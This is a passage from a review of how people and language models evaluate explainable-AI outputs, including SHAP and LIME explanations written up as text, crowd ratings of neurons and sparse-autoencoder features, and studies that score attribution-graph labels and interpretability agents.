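Nobody tested whether people understood more with the text. Although each explanation had six parts with headings, people spent only about 5% longer on pages with the text, a difference that could be due to chance. Some may have used the text to save time on the chart, while others may have skimmed it and felt reassured that there was an explanation.

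The text also included facts that the display did not show. For example, the text beside a heat map of a circuit board reported that such maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3% in an earlier study. The researchers had prompted the language model to include improvements like this. A reader who learned this could reasonably trust the prediction more without understanding the heat map any better.

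Truss and colleagues calculate that almost all of the gain in trust, 0.24 of 0.26 points, is statistically attributable to the gain in perceived understanding. But both figures come from single questions about the same page, so a halo effect could account for the link. The researchers acknowledge that the text may have created an illusion of understanding, and they recommend comprehension checks, error-detection tasks and measures of reliance for high-stakes uses. (A later section takes up persuasive language-model explanations in dermatology.)

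### How a side-by-side comparison widens the gap

*Mind the XAI Gap* (Paraschou, Arapakis and colleagues, 2025) compared a LIME chart with a paragraph written by the language model Llama 3. Both explained a model that used fitness-tracker data to classify people's well-being as positive or negative. The 56 readers were not specialists in explainable AI, but 39 came from science, technology, engineering or mathematics. They rated each explanation on scales between opposite words, such as from "confusing" (−3) to "clear" (3).

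| Comparison | LIME chart | Language-model text |
|---|---|---|
| Each reader saw one explanation (25 and 31 people) | 0.12 | 0.71 |
| Each reader saw both (56 people) | −0.30 | 1.05 |

People rated the text clearly higher than the chart only when they saw both. The average gap was 1.35 points in that comparison and 0.59 points in separate groups, where it could easily be due to chance. Having the same people rate both makes a gap easier to detect because each person's general strictness cancels out, but that doesn't explain why the average gap was larger. A chart that seems acceptable alone may look confusing next to a readable paragraph, and people who see both can also guess which one the researchers hope they will prefer. Side-by-side ratings may suit a designer choosing between two displays, while separate groups are closer to ordinary use, where people see only one.

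This study did not hold the scores constant. The researchers gave Llama 3 the tracker data, the predicted group and several worked examples with LIME scores, and asked it to estimate the importance of each input itself rather than translate the LIME chart. Paraschou and colleagues explain that, in the published example, the LIME chart shows sedentary minutes counting against well-being and lightly active minutes counting in its favour. Llama 3's paragraph for the same record mentions neither and attributes the result to a low step count and few "exertion points".

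Over 20 test cases, Llama 3's rankings of the inputs had an average correlation of 0.92 with LIME's when it was given worked examples. Without them, the correlation was 0.01, so the rankings were essentially unrelated. Yet the paragraphs it wrote without examples had no grammatical errors and scored slightly higher for coherence than those it wrote with several. A reader asked to rate their clarity could not have noticed that they didn't match LIME's rankings.

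### The preferred chart can be the harder one to read

*Explainable AI Visualisations for ICU Intubation Risk*, an article on HealthManagement.org, summarises a 2026 study by Xian, Mehandjiev and colleagues. They built a model that uses ten measurements from the previous six hours to estimate whether an intensive-care patient will need a breathing tube within the next hour. They displayed its SHAP scores as a force plot (which shows which inputs raise or lower the estimated risk), a bar chart and a heat map, all adapted to show changes over time. An online survey asked 206 clinicians which display they preferred and tested their comprehension.

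| Display | Preferred by | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map | about 55% | 76% |
| Force plot | 30% | 92% |
| Bar chart | 15% | 90% |

The heat map was the most popular display and received the highest ratings for usefulness and ease of use, about 3.8 out of 5, but it had the lowest comprehension score. Ratings alone would have supported choosing it, without showing that clinicians misread it more often.

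The comprehension scores came from only seven questions across the three displays, so one difficult question could lower a display's score considerably. The questions were apparently not spread evenly, because the average over all questions was 78%, whereas an equal number for each display would have given 86%. The heat map's popularity may also be partly due to its showing the patient's measurements and the SHAP scores together, while users of the other displays had to combine the two themselves. Clinicians may sensibly accept some extra difficulty in exchange for seeing the measurements, especially if the heat map becomes easier to read with practice.

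*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024), a study of explanations of cancer-risk scores, found that format often mattered more than content. A later section covers the study in more detail.

### Two experts check the text against the scores

In *Generative Explainability for Next-Generation Networks* (Rezaei, Ayoub and colleagues, 2026), two senior researchers judged whether the words added to the scores agreed with them, which readers in the comparisons so far were not asked to do. The model being explained predicts the error rate of a planned route through an optical-fibre network. The language model DeepSeek-R1 explained 40 of these predictions twice, using a different prompt each time. The simple prompt contained the SHAP scores and a request to say what they meant. The longer, structured prompt also included SHAP interaction values, which measure how far the joint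 effect of two inputs differs from the sum of their separate effects.

The judges worked independently and did not know which prompt had produced each text. They marked whether each text was correct and whether it covered the most important points, then rated the usefulness of the correct ones from 0 to 5.

| Measure | Simple prompt | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96.3% | 97.5% |
| Covers the main points | 88.8% | 95.0% |
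| Usefulness | 3.77 | 4.38 |

With 80 judgements for each prompt, the difference in correctness is one judgement and the difference in coverage is five. The gain in usefulness is larger, but it comes from two people with long experience of explanation methods for optical networks. They could judge the text's accuracy better than most network engineers could, but they couldn't judge whether those engineers would find it clear. The study compares two ways of prompting a language model, and because it had no condition with the SHAP chart alone, it can't show that either text is better than the chart.

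In one example from the paper, the two prompts produced opposite readings of the same SHAP score, −0.0033 for a route's number of spans (the sections into which the fibre is divided). The text from the simple prompt concluded that more spans reduce errors, while the text from the structured prompt concluded that fewer spans do. The score alone can't settle this, because it compares the prediction for the route's actual six spans with a baseline and doesn't show what would happen if the number changed. Another route in the paper, with 13 spans, has a positive score, which makes the structured prompt's reading more likely. But both texts are worded with equal confidence, and an engineer who trusted the one from the simple prompt might add spans to a route that needs fewer.

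The structured prompt introduces a different risk because it encourages the language model to explain away surprising scores. It instructs the language model to check the interaction values and revise its conclusion if an input's effect contradicts what experts would expect. Sometimes this will lead to the real reason for a surprising score, but the score may also be the first sign that the predictive model has learned something wrong.

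### When the text follows expectations instead of the scores

Researchers can check part of a text automatically. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a program that extracts each input's rank, value and direction of effect from the text, compares them with the original SHAP table and reports any mismatch. For example, if a text says that low savings raised a predicted credit risk but the SHAP score is negative, the direction is wrong.

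*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) applied the same three kinds of check to texts by several language models. In one credit data set, many mistakes involved facts that sound bad for an applicant but had favourable SHAP scores, such as having no checking account or a "critical" credit history. Across the data sets, 86% of the errors in direction presented a favourable input as a reason for an unfavourable decision. The language models had apparently written what a reader would expect, or what would justify the decision. Such an error makes an explanation more plausible but less faithful, so people who rate explanations by how well they agree with their own knowledge might rate it higher.

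A written explanation can match the SHAP table perfectly even when the scores misrepresent the model or the model is working from bad data. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested the case of bad data with forecasts of a household's electricity use. They altered the record of past consumption so that it looked low in cold weeks and high in warm ones, then had language models describe the resulting SHAP scores. Readers recognised the forecasts as unreliable in 30% of cases without the text and in 15% with it.

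Those readers were language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, so the result is only a hypothesis about people. The same is true of a second test, in which some readers received a text written for a different week. Their average confidence was 3.90 out of 5, compared with 3.95 for readers of the right text and 3.81 for readers without a text. Lukassen and colleagues found no significant difference in confidence between the right text and the wrong one. Giving some doctors in the blood-order experiment a clinical text from another patient would show whether doctors were responding to the interpretation's content or merely to its presence.

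## Human ratings of the parts from which circuits are built

A physician can rate a SHAP chart without knowing how the model works inside, but few people could rate an attribution graph without that knowledge. Most of the human evidence about circuits concerns their parts. In the typical study, people look at one neuron or internal feature at a time, without seeing what it connects to, and judge whether it has a recognisable meaning.

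### How people describe and check a unit

People rate neurons and internal features in much the same way. As with the labels in an attribution graph, a person or a language model looks at the texts or images that activate the unit most and writes a short description, such as "legal clauses", or scores how easy it was to find one. Someone then checks the description by using it to predict where the unit will be active on further inputs.

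Language models now do much of the work of describing units and checking the descriptions. In *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) list 11 studies in which a language model predicts a unit's activity from its description, and seven in which people judge descriptions or units. The seven studies cover different qualities, including correctness, readability and plausibility. Feldhus and Kopf also cite an early project in which GPT-4 described every neuron in the language model GPT-2 XL. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons scored 0.8 or more, where 1 means the predicted activity matched the real activity perfectly.

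It is hard to tell from a low score whether the sentence describes a clear unit poorly or the unit has no clear meaning. Paulo and Belrose (2026) object to the usual scores for this reason in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*.

One test for image models avoids the problem by leaving out the description. As *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) explains, participants see the nine images that activate a neuron most and the nine that activate it least. They then pick which of two new images also activates it strongly. The neuron's score is the share of people who choose correctly, and guessing gives 50%. This is closer to a test of simulatability than to a rating, though people might pass by matching colours or textures that they couldn't put into words. (A later section covers how such scores vary with a model's size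 and design.)

### Ratings by machine-learning researchers

Much of the early evidence on language models comes from people who develop the methods. In 2023, a team at Anthropic rated neurons and internal features of a one-layer language model. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024) compared an ordinary sparse autoencoder with a new design, and *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) compared three newer designs. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) compared the features in its circuits with randomly chosen features.

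| Ratings | Raters | Scale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's team | one of the researchers | 0 to 14 | median 12 for features, 0 for neurons |
| *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* | 5 people for one model, 7 for another | no, maybe, yes | new design slightly higher, p = 0.060 |
| *Jumping Ahead* | 5 people | no, maybe, yes | all three designs similar |
| *Sparse Feature Circuits* | machine-learning researchers | 0 to 100 | 52.8 for random features, 62.3 and 81.5 for features in circuits |

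Anthropic's rater first formed a hypothesis about what a unit stood for. He then gave the unit up to 3 points for his confidence in the hypothesis, 5 for how well it fitted the words that activated the unit, 3 for how well it fitted the words the unit made more likely to come next, and 3 for being specific. The median score for neurons was 0, which means that he usually could not form a hypothesis. He did not know which units were neurons, although someone that familiar with the material could probably often guess, and he had helped to write the scoring rules. Still, it would take a lot of bias to produce the gap between a median of 0 for neurons and 12 for features. The result describes the better features, because the team had already excluded 460 of the 4,096 for being active rarely or never.

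The two autoencoder papers introduced designs that reproduce a model's activity more accurately, and the researchers used ratings only to check that the features had not become harder to understand. In the first paper, raters judged 342 features in random order without knowing which design each came from, although a technical problem revealed which part of the model some features belonged to. With "no" counted as 0, "maybe" as 1 and "yes" as 2, the new design averaged 0.13 higher, with a 90% interval from 0 to 0.26. This is good evidence that its features are no harder to understand, but only weak evidence that they are easier. Each rater judged different features, so the study couldn't measure whether raters would agree about the same one.

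The "similar" result in *Jumping Ahead* is less precise because it comes from 135 ratings for each design. With that many ratings, a gap of about 12 percentage points in the share of "yes" answers could still be due to chance. The paper also expresses doubt about how well such ratings track what makes features useful for work such as circuit analysis.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* calls its raters crowdworkers, but they came from the Slack group of ARENA, a training programme for AI safety researchers. They rated features as much easier to interpret than neurons. Features in circuits also scored higher than randomly chosen ones, perhaps because the method selects features for their effect on one well-defined task, which makes their meaning easier to guess.

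None of these studies chose raters for their knowledge of the texts' subject matter, though that knowledge sometimes matters. Anthropic's team found three features that respond to base64, a way of writing computer data as strings of letters and digits. One responds more to letters and another to digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers decoded the strings and saw that it responded to those containing ordinary text. A rater who didn't think of decoding them would have marked a consistent feature as unclear.

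### Why the strongest activations mislead

Suppose a neuron in an image model responds to mountain goats and nothing else. The descriptions "mountain goat" and "animal" both fit all the images that activate it most, so a rater who sees only those images has no reason to rate "animal" lower.

*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) points out that ratings of this kind measure only recall, the share of strongly activating inputs that the description covers. The description "animals" could therefore be rated highly even if many animals leave the neuron inactive. The ratings also miss inputs that activate the neuron weakly. For example, if a neuron responds strongly to trains and less strongly to insects, its top images would show only trains.

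Anthropic's team had the same concern, so it divided each unit's activity into 11 equal ranges and sampled from all of them. The rater's hypotheses fitted examples from the stronger ranges better than those from the weaker ones. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* also argues that labels based on extreme activations leave out useful information. The first of the two autoencoder papers asked raters to explain the strongest examples in particular, while *Jumping Ahead* showed raters examples from the full range.

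Oikarinen and colleagues score a description by its correlation with the neuron's activity over all images:

ρ = average of [(a − mean of a) / SD of a] × [(c − mean of c) / SD of c]

Here a is the neuron's activity for an image, and c is 1 if the description fits the image and 0 if it doesn't. If 100 of 1,000 images show animals, including 10 mountain goats, and the neuron's activity is 1 for the goats and 0 for everything else, then "mountain goat" scores 1.0 and "animal" scores 0.30. Both descriptions would get full marks on the top ten images.

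### Which images to show

To calculate this correlation exactly, people would have to label every image. With 50,000 images, three raters for each and 0.4 cents per answer, labeling would cost $600 for one description of one neuron. A random sample is cheaper but often useless. If 50 of the images show a mountain goat, a random sample of 180 will contain no goats about five times in six.

The final version of the study, *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026), appeared at the computer-vision conference CVPR. It uses importance sampling, which picks informative images more often and then corrects for having done so:

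1. SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a picture matches a phrase, makes a rough guess about whether the description fits each image.
2. The neuron's activity and SigLIP's guess, both measured from their averages, are multiplied together. The larger the product, whatever its sign, the likelier the image is to enter the sample.
3. A fifth of the selection ignores these products, so every image has some chance of appearing even if SigLIP is wrong about it.
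4. After people have labelled the sample, each image counts in proportion to its ordinary chance of selection divided by its actual chance. An image that was ten times as likely to appear as in a random sample counts a tenth as much.

The correction keeps SigLIP's mistakes from biasing the result, but the savings depend on how accurately SigLIP recognises the concept. In simulations with 180 images, the average error for concepts that SigLIP recognised almost perfectly was 9%, compared with 68% with random sampling. For concepts that it recognised little better than chance, the error was 27% with either method.

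### How to combine unreliable answers

The raters were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They saw a description with 15 images and selected the images that matched it. In a trial with known answers, about 23% of their labels were wrong, which is a serious problem when few images match the description. If these errors were spread evenly across all 50,000 images, a majority vote of three raters would correctly mark about 43 of the 50 images of goats and wrongly mark about 6,700 other images.

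The study therefore replaces the vote with a probability from Bayes' rule:

P(fits | answers) = P(answers | fits) × P(fits) / P(answers)

P(fits) is the probability before anyone has looked. The study uses 5% for every image when it relies on human answers alone, and SigLIP's estimate for each image in a hybrid version. With an error rate of 23%, three raters' answers lead to these probabilities:

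| "Yes" answers | Majority vote | Starting from 5% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | fits | 66% | 97% |
| 2 of 3 | fits | 15% | 77% |
| 1 of 3 | does not fit | 2% | 23% |
| 0 of 3 | does not fit | 0.1% | 3% |

Two "yes" answers out of three are therefore poor evidence of a goat in a random picture, but fairly good evidence if SigLIP's output already indicated that one was likely. The calculation assumes that all images are equally hard to judge, which can't be true. Oikarinen and colleagues tried a version with a separate error rate for each image, and it did slightly worse.

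Importance sampling cut the number of images needed for a given accuracy by a factor of about 13, and the Bayesian method cut the number of ratings needed per image by a factor of about 3. Together they made the study roughly 40 times cheaper, at $2,160 instead of about $90,000. The 2025 version reported a 150-fold saving, based on a trial with five neurons whose meanings were unusually clear. The later trial used ten neurons, and its raters had a higher error rate, 23% instead of 13%.

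### Which descriptions came out best

The main study tested five ways of describing neurons on 100 neurons from each of two image-recognition networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16. For each description, three raters judged each of 180 images. Linear Explanations normally describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, but here it could use only one concept. CLIP-Dissect and INVERT also look for the best-matching concept, while Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA have a language model write a description. The table gives average correlations.

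| Method | ResNet-50, people only | ResNet-50, hybrid | ViT-B-16, people only | ViT-B-16, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is because it is the only method designed to fit a neuron's whole range of activity. The language models were given mostly the examples that activated a neuron most strongly, and they often wrote descriptions that were too specific, although MAIA produced the best description for some neurons.

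There are reasons for caution about Linear Explanations' win. Oikarinen and Weng, two of the study's four authors, invented both Linear Explanations and CLIP-Dissect. The tested version of Linear Explanations learned its concepts from SigLIP, a model the study also used to help choose the five finalists and to set the starting probabilities for the hybrid scores. With human answers alone, Linear Explanations' lead over CLIP-Dissect was not significant for either network (p = 0.06 and p = 0.43).

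But the human answers alone are also the noisier measure. In the trial, SigLIP without any raters was about as accurate as 800 human answers per neuron, and the main study collected only 540 per description. The researchers also ran a check without raters, using the descriptions to pick neurons for recognising new kinds of image. Linear Explanations did best there as well, though on one of the three image collections it led CLIP-Dissect by only 0.727 to 0.726. I trust its lead over the language-model methods more than its lead over CLIP-Dissect.

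The correlations are low for every method. A few ViT-B-16 neurons scored above 0.5, including one that seems to respond only to mountain goats and ibex, but most neurons have no good short description.

The raters also agreed poorly with one another. Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.27 for ResNet-50 and 0.19 for ViT-B-16. In the trial it was 0.40 for the crowd workers and 0.77 for three of the authors, so more careful raters would improve agreement. Some of the disagreement came from useless descriptions such as "Undetermined Selectivity". Oikarinen and colleagues warn that crowd workers may favour simple descriptions over ones that require special knowledge, and they suggest using domain experts for specialised subjects.

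These results are about neurons in image models. The language-model methods might do better on features from sparse autoencoders, which tend to have one meaning each. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) note that few studies have had people compare neurons and these features directly.

### Why clear parts do not make a clear circuit

A label such as "mountain goat" describes what activates a unit. To follow a circuit, the reader also needs to know how the unit affects later units, which most of these ratings don't cover. Anthropic's scoring rules did include a unit's effect on the next word, but that effect is easier to see in a model with one layer, where no later layers can change it.

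Marks and colleagues traced a circuit that picks the verb in sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like does". Some of its features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect where the inserted clause ends, and others promote singular or plural verbs. Each of these is easy to understand, but the connections between them explain how the model matches the verb to "athlete" rather than "managers". Features at the end of the clause pick up whether the main subject is singular or plural and carry that information to the verb. A reader could rate every feature's label as perfectly clear without working out how the model chooses the verb.

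Units with several meanings make a circuit's connections harder to follow. Oikarinen and colleagues show a ResNet-50 neuron that responds to both trains and invertebrates. If an arrow leads from this neuron to another unit, the reader has to work out which meaning applies to the image. Sparse autoencoders reduce this problem, but one behaviour can still involve several mechanisms. Marks and colleagues grouped cases in which a model predicts the word "to", expecting a single mechanism, and found two.

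Longer paths through a circuit are also more likely to contain a wrong label. If 90% of labels are right and the errors are independent, all five labels on a path of five units will be right only 59% of the time.

The verb circuit has 86 nodes, which could form up to 3,655 pairs. Some of the nodes stand for activity that the autoencoders failed to capture, so nobody can label them. Marks and colleagues kept the circuit this small so that they could annotate it by hand. On its own it recovers only 21% of the model's performance on the task, and a more faithful version would need more nodes. The published summary groups the nodes into a few boxes, and the ratings of single features do not test that grouping.

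Understanding a circuit's parts is enough for some purposes. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. They read the 67 features in its circuit, judged 55 irrelevant to the profession, and switched those off. On a balanced set of biographies, the classifier's accuracy at identifying the profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and the share of its answers that matched the person's gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The researchers could judge each feature separately because they only needed to know whether it was relevant to the profession, not how the 67 features worked together.

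## Explanations of whole circuits: who has judged them and how

No published study seems to have asked domain experts to rate SHAP, LIME and circuit explanations on the same scale. Nearly all the people who have judged explanations of whole circuits are interpretability researchers, and language models have done much of the remaining judging.

A fair comparison would be hard, partly because the explanations answer different questions. If a cardiologist rates a SHAP chart as more useful than a circuit diagram, she may only mean that she cares more about which measurements mattered than how the model combined them.

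The models usually differ too. Many expert panels rate explanations of models that work on tables of measurements. One common type, a large collection of decision trees, has no attention heads or layers of neurons to trace. The standard examples in circuit research are sentences about the capital of Texas or about who gave whom a drink, and medical training doesn't help a physician judge explanations of these.

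The two kinds of explanation also have different users. For *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, Calderon and Reichart (2024) collected about 2,000 papers on explaining models of text and had a language model label the method in each. Among the papers from 2023 and 2024 that did not involve large language models, SHAP and LIME accounted for 6.3% of those from natural language processing, the field that develops models of text, and 17.5% of those from other fields. Circuit-style methods accounted for 10.6% and 2.5%, respectively.

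Calderon and Reichart conclude that people who don't develop models are less interested in the models' internal components, but they counted papers rather than polling people. They also think SHAP and LIME are popular because their software is easy to use, so a lack of convenient tools for studying internal components could explain some of the difference in interest.

### From a raw graph to a readable account

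An attribution graph needs a lot of work before anyone can judge its clarity. Birardi and Paulo (2026) automated this work in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* and tried their method on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, using the familiar prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is".

The first step is pruning, which removes the least influential internal features. Birardi and Paulo had 1,182 features left after this step. The number depends on the pruning threshold and on the network that supplies the features. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, studied the same sentence and model but used a different network and pruned more heavily, which left 42.

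The next step is to work out what each feature does. One late feature is active on the final "is" of the Dallas prompt, so it could be mistaken for a detector of that word. Birardi and Paulo's program also ran the model on five related prompts, where the feature was by far most active on a "the" just before "capital". The program therefore named it "Say (capital)", meaning that it makes the model more likely to write "capital" next. The feature was also moderately active just before "Austin", so "say a capital city" might fit better.

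Finally, the program puts features with the same role and name into one box. It placed 458 of the 1,182 features in eight boxes, such as "Dallas", "Texas" and "Say (Austin)", and left out the rest. An existing human-made diagram for the same prompt is much sparser.

| | Automated diagram | Hand-made diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Features included | 458 | 21 |
| Boxes | 8 | 5 |
| Completeness | 0.83 | 0.70 |
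| Replacement | 0.53 | 0.30 |

Completeness is the share of the influence on the diagram's nodes that comes from features in the diagram. Replacement is the share of the input words' influence on the output that passes through those features. Adding features tends to raise both scores, but neither measures how easily a person can follow the diagram.

Birardi and Paulo judged the boxes by intervening in the model. In prompts about the other 49 states, they suppressed the features labelled with that state, its city or its capital, and amplified those labelled Dallas, Texas or Austin. If the labels are right, the model should answer "Austin". It did so for 40 of the 49 states with the automated boxes, and for 38 when the Texan boxes came from the hand-made diagram. Using the same number of random features at the same depth never produced "Austin".

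A swap counted as a success if any of several combinations of boxes worked, but the random features had no success under similarly generous rules. The labels therefore identify something the model uses, at least for state capitals. When the researchers applied the method to questions about who painted a picture, only 18.9% of swaps worked. Nobody showed readers the two Dallas diagrams, so we don't know which is clearer.

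### People, language models and known answers

Patel and colleagues report that fully labelling a graph by hand can take a researcher one or two hours. In their system, a language model, GPT-5 mini, describes each feature and then sorts the descriptions into groups. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups neurons by which input words activate them and which next words they promote, and a language model then labels each group. HYVE, from *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026), is an agent (a language model that plans and runs its own experiments). It proposes a role for one component at a time, tests the proposal by intervening, and tries again if the test fails.

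| System | What people did | What language models judged | Other checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAG | one expert wrote labels for eight groups | the expert's labels and the system's | switching groups off |
| Patel and colleagues' system | annotated 15 graphs, reviewed a few results | the groups made by people and by the system | 100 questions with a known intermediate step |
| HYVE | two judged 17 components, three judged another 10 | all 163 components | the program behind each circuit |

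To score a label, ADAG gives it and the text to a second language model, called a simulator, which guesses how strongly each word is connected with the group. The score is the correlation between these guesses and the real values. An expert and ADAG labelled the same eight groups from the Dallas circuit. For the words that activate a group, the expert's labels averaged 0.78 and ADAG's averaged 0.77. For the words that a group promotes, the expert's averaged 0.65 and ADAG's averaged 0.81.

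Arora and colleagues call the second result "vastly better" than the human labels, but the comparison was uneven. The system's labels were the best of 20 attempts, chosen by the same score used in the comparison. For promoted words, Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrote the system's labels and guessed from them, and it may guess better from its own phrasing. The comparison shows that a language model can use the labels, but they could still be obscure to a person.

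ADAG's interventions provide a harder test of the labels. The researchers used a prompt about leftover pills, to which Llama 3.1 8B gave dangerous advice in 28% of its answers. Switching off the group labelled "medication safety deflection" lowered that rate to 0%, although a reader would expect this easily understood label to mean that the rate would rise. Switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" raised it to 56%. The group with the cryptic label "ridiculous-to-introductory", which responds to the word "ridiculous", was one of the most useful. Doubling its activity raised the rate to 90%. Ranking these three labels by clarity would probably put them in the wrong order of usefulness.

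Patel and colleagues compared their system's groups of features with groups that people had made for 15 graphs. In one test, a language model had to use a description of a group to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to it. It succeeded 67% of the time with the human groups and 83% with the system's groups when the system worked on the 100 most influential features. In the other test, the model had to pick the five text samples out of ten that activated a feature in the group, and it scored 82% with both the human groups and the system's.

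The first test suits the system because the system groups features with similar descriptions. People can also consider a feature's position and connections in the graph, which the system doesn't use. The system had no advantage on the second test, which depends less directly on the descriptions. Neither test used the names people had given their groups, because a language model wrote new descriptions for all the groups.

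The system did well on questions about capitals, producing a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 cases. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to show how the model is known to add. The researchers also ran it on 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, had GPT-5.4 pick the ten most interesting graphs, and read those themselves. They found two interesting. In one, the model had to continue a sentence about a highway that follows "the North", and features for rivers were active before it wrote "Fork".

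The test of HYVE has the best answer key, because Khan and colleagues used 84 small models in which each component carries out a known step of a written program. For example, in a model that calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x", one component marks every "x" and another averages the marks. They ran HYVE with four language models and scored whether HYVE put each component in the right category, described its role correctly and worked out the whole task. The last row of the table is from a separate test on an addition circuit in Llama 3 8B, an ordinary language model.

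| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right category, of five | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of role descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Whole task right | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Roles right in Llama 3, of ten | 6 | 8 | 1 | not tested |

Always choosing the most common category would be right 44% of the time, so the result in the first row is less impressive than it looks. Two language models scored the descriptions and tasks against the answer key, and Khan and colleagues kept the lower score because language models can score their own writing too highly. On a sample of 17 components, the models' scores agreed well with two people's (kappa 0.76 for roles and 0.80 for tasks), though the two people agreed more closely with each other (0.83 and 0.96). The crowd workers who judged neurons in the previous section agreed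 far less, but they had no answer key.

Language models can therefore apply an answer key about as well as people can, at least to short descriptions of small circuits. This doesn't show that they are good judges of clarity, which neither they nor the two people rated. Success on the small models also poorly predicted success on Llama 3. Gemini wrote the best descriptions in the main benchmark, but three human raters found that seven of the ten roles it assigned to components in Llama 3 were wrong. It often said that a component produced the answer when the component's activity only matched the answer.

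### Published explanations as an answer key

For ordinary language models, the closest substitute for a known correct explanation is one that researchers have already published. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable this standard is in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. They gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits and asked it to explain them. GPT-5 then matched each explanation to one of the descriptions in the original paper. The agent appeared competitive with the human researchers, but this result had several weaknesses.

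One was memory, since Claude could list individual heads in the "Mary and John" circuit and their roles without running any experiments. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorized the answers. To test whether the agent used its experimental results at all, Haklay and colleagues mixed them with shuffled data. Performance barely changed until the shuffled share passed 70%, then dropped sharply. The drop means the agent was not relying only on memory, though memory may have helped it cope with smaller amounts of shuffled data.

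The published descriptions can also be wrong or incomplete. One paper called a head in the small model Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the word before the current one. Across 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that avoided the label out of caution would have lost a point.

Comparing only the final answers also doesn't show how the agent found them. In the same study, a language model that received a fixed set of results and answered in one pass scored about as well as the agent that designed its own experiments. Khan and colleagues found something similar on 31 of their circuits, where Claude Code, a general programming agent, identified the task as often as HYVE did. Claude Code intervened in the model in only 15 cases, and in four of the others it guessed the task from the examples without loading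 the model. An expert who read only the finished explanations could not have told which ones had been tested.

Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. They swap the part of each head that decides where to look (KQ) and the part that decides what to copy (OV), and define the distance between heads as

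distance = ½ × (√JSD after swapping KQ + √JSD after swapping OV)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much the model's probabilities for the next word change. The silhouette score measures how well heads are grouped, and is higher when they are close to their own group and far from others. If a head's average distance is 0.2 to its own group and 0.4 to the nearest other group, its silhouette score is (0.4 − 0.2) / 0.4 = 0.5.

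On five circuits, the published groupings averaged between 0.02 and 0.21, the agent's between −0.13 and 0.07, and random groupings between −0.28 and −0.18. The published groupings were better than the agent's typical ones, but even they were only loosely coherent by this measure. Haklay and colleagues present the measure as a proof of concept. It tests which heads belong together, but not whether anyone can understand the description of what they do.

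### A quality score without readers

In *Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations*, Mahale (2026) had a language model explain why GPT-2 small continues the drink sentence with "Mary", and compared its explanations with fixed templates. The language model's explanations scored 99% for quality and the templates 60%, but nobody read the explanations to produce these scores.

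The score is the share of five items that a text contains: the name of an attention head, an attention percentage, the predicted word, the recipient's name and the giver's name. The predicted word is the recipient's name, so "Mary" counts for two points. The template included no percentage and never mentioned John, so it could score at most three out of five. Adding both would raise its score to 100% without making it easier to understand. One of the language model's texts contains the phrase "L9H9 attends to Mary with 66.5% attention", which earns points even though most readers don't know what L9H9 is. Mahale lists the lack of human evaluation among the paper's limitations.

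The paper's test of faithfulness also needs a careful look. Sufficiency is meant to measure whether the heads named in the explanation account for the prediction, and comprehensiveness is how much the model's preference for "Mary" shrinks when those heads are switched off. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × sufficiency × comprehensiveness / (sufficiency + comprehensiveness)

| Heads | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | F1 |
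|---|---|---|---|
| Six found by activation patching | 100.0% | 22.0% | 36.0% |
| Six chosen at random | 46.7% | 28.8% | 35.6% |
| Chosen by their attention patterns | 16.7% | 26.6% | 20.6% |

Mahale emphasises that the patching method beat the attention method by 75%. But it beat random heads by only 0.4 points, and switching off the random heads did slightly more damage. The patched heads score much better than random heads on sufficiency, so they are probably not an arbitrary choice, although the paper elsewhere attributes only 61.4% of the effect to them. Backup heads may explain the low comprehensiveness. Even so, the six heads are a poor explanation of the answer if the model mostly keeps its preference without them.

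### The nearest evidence from experts

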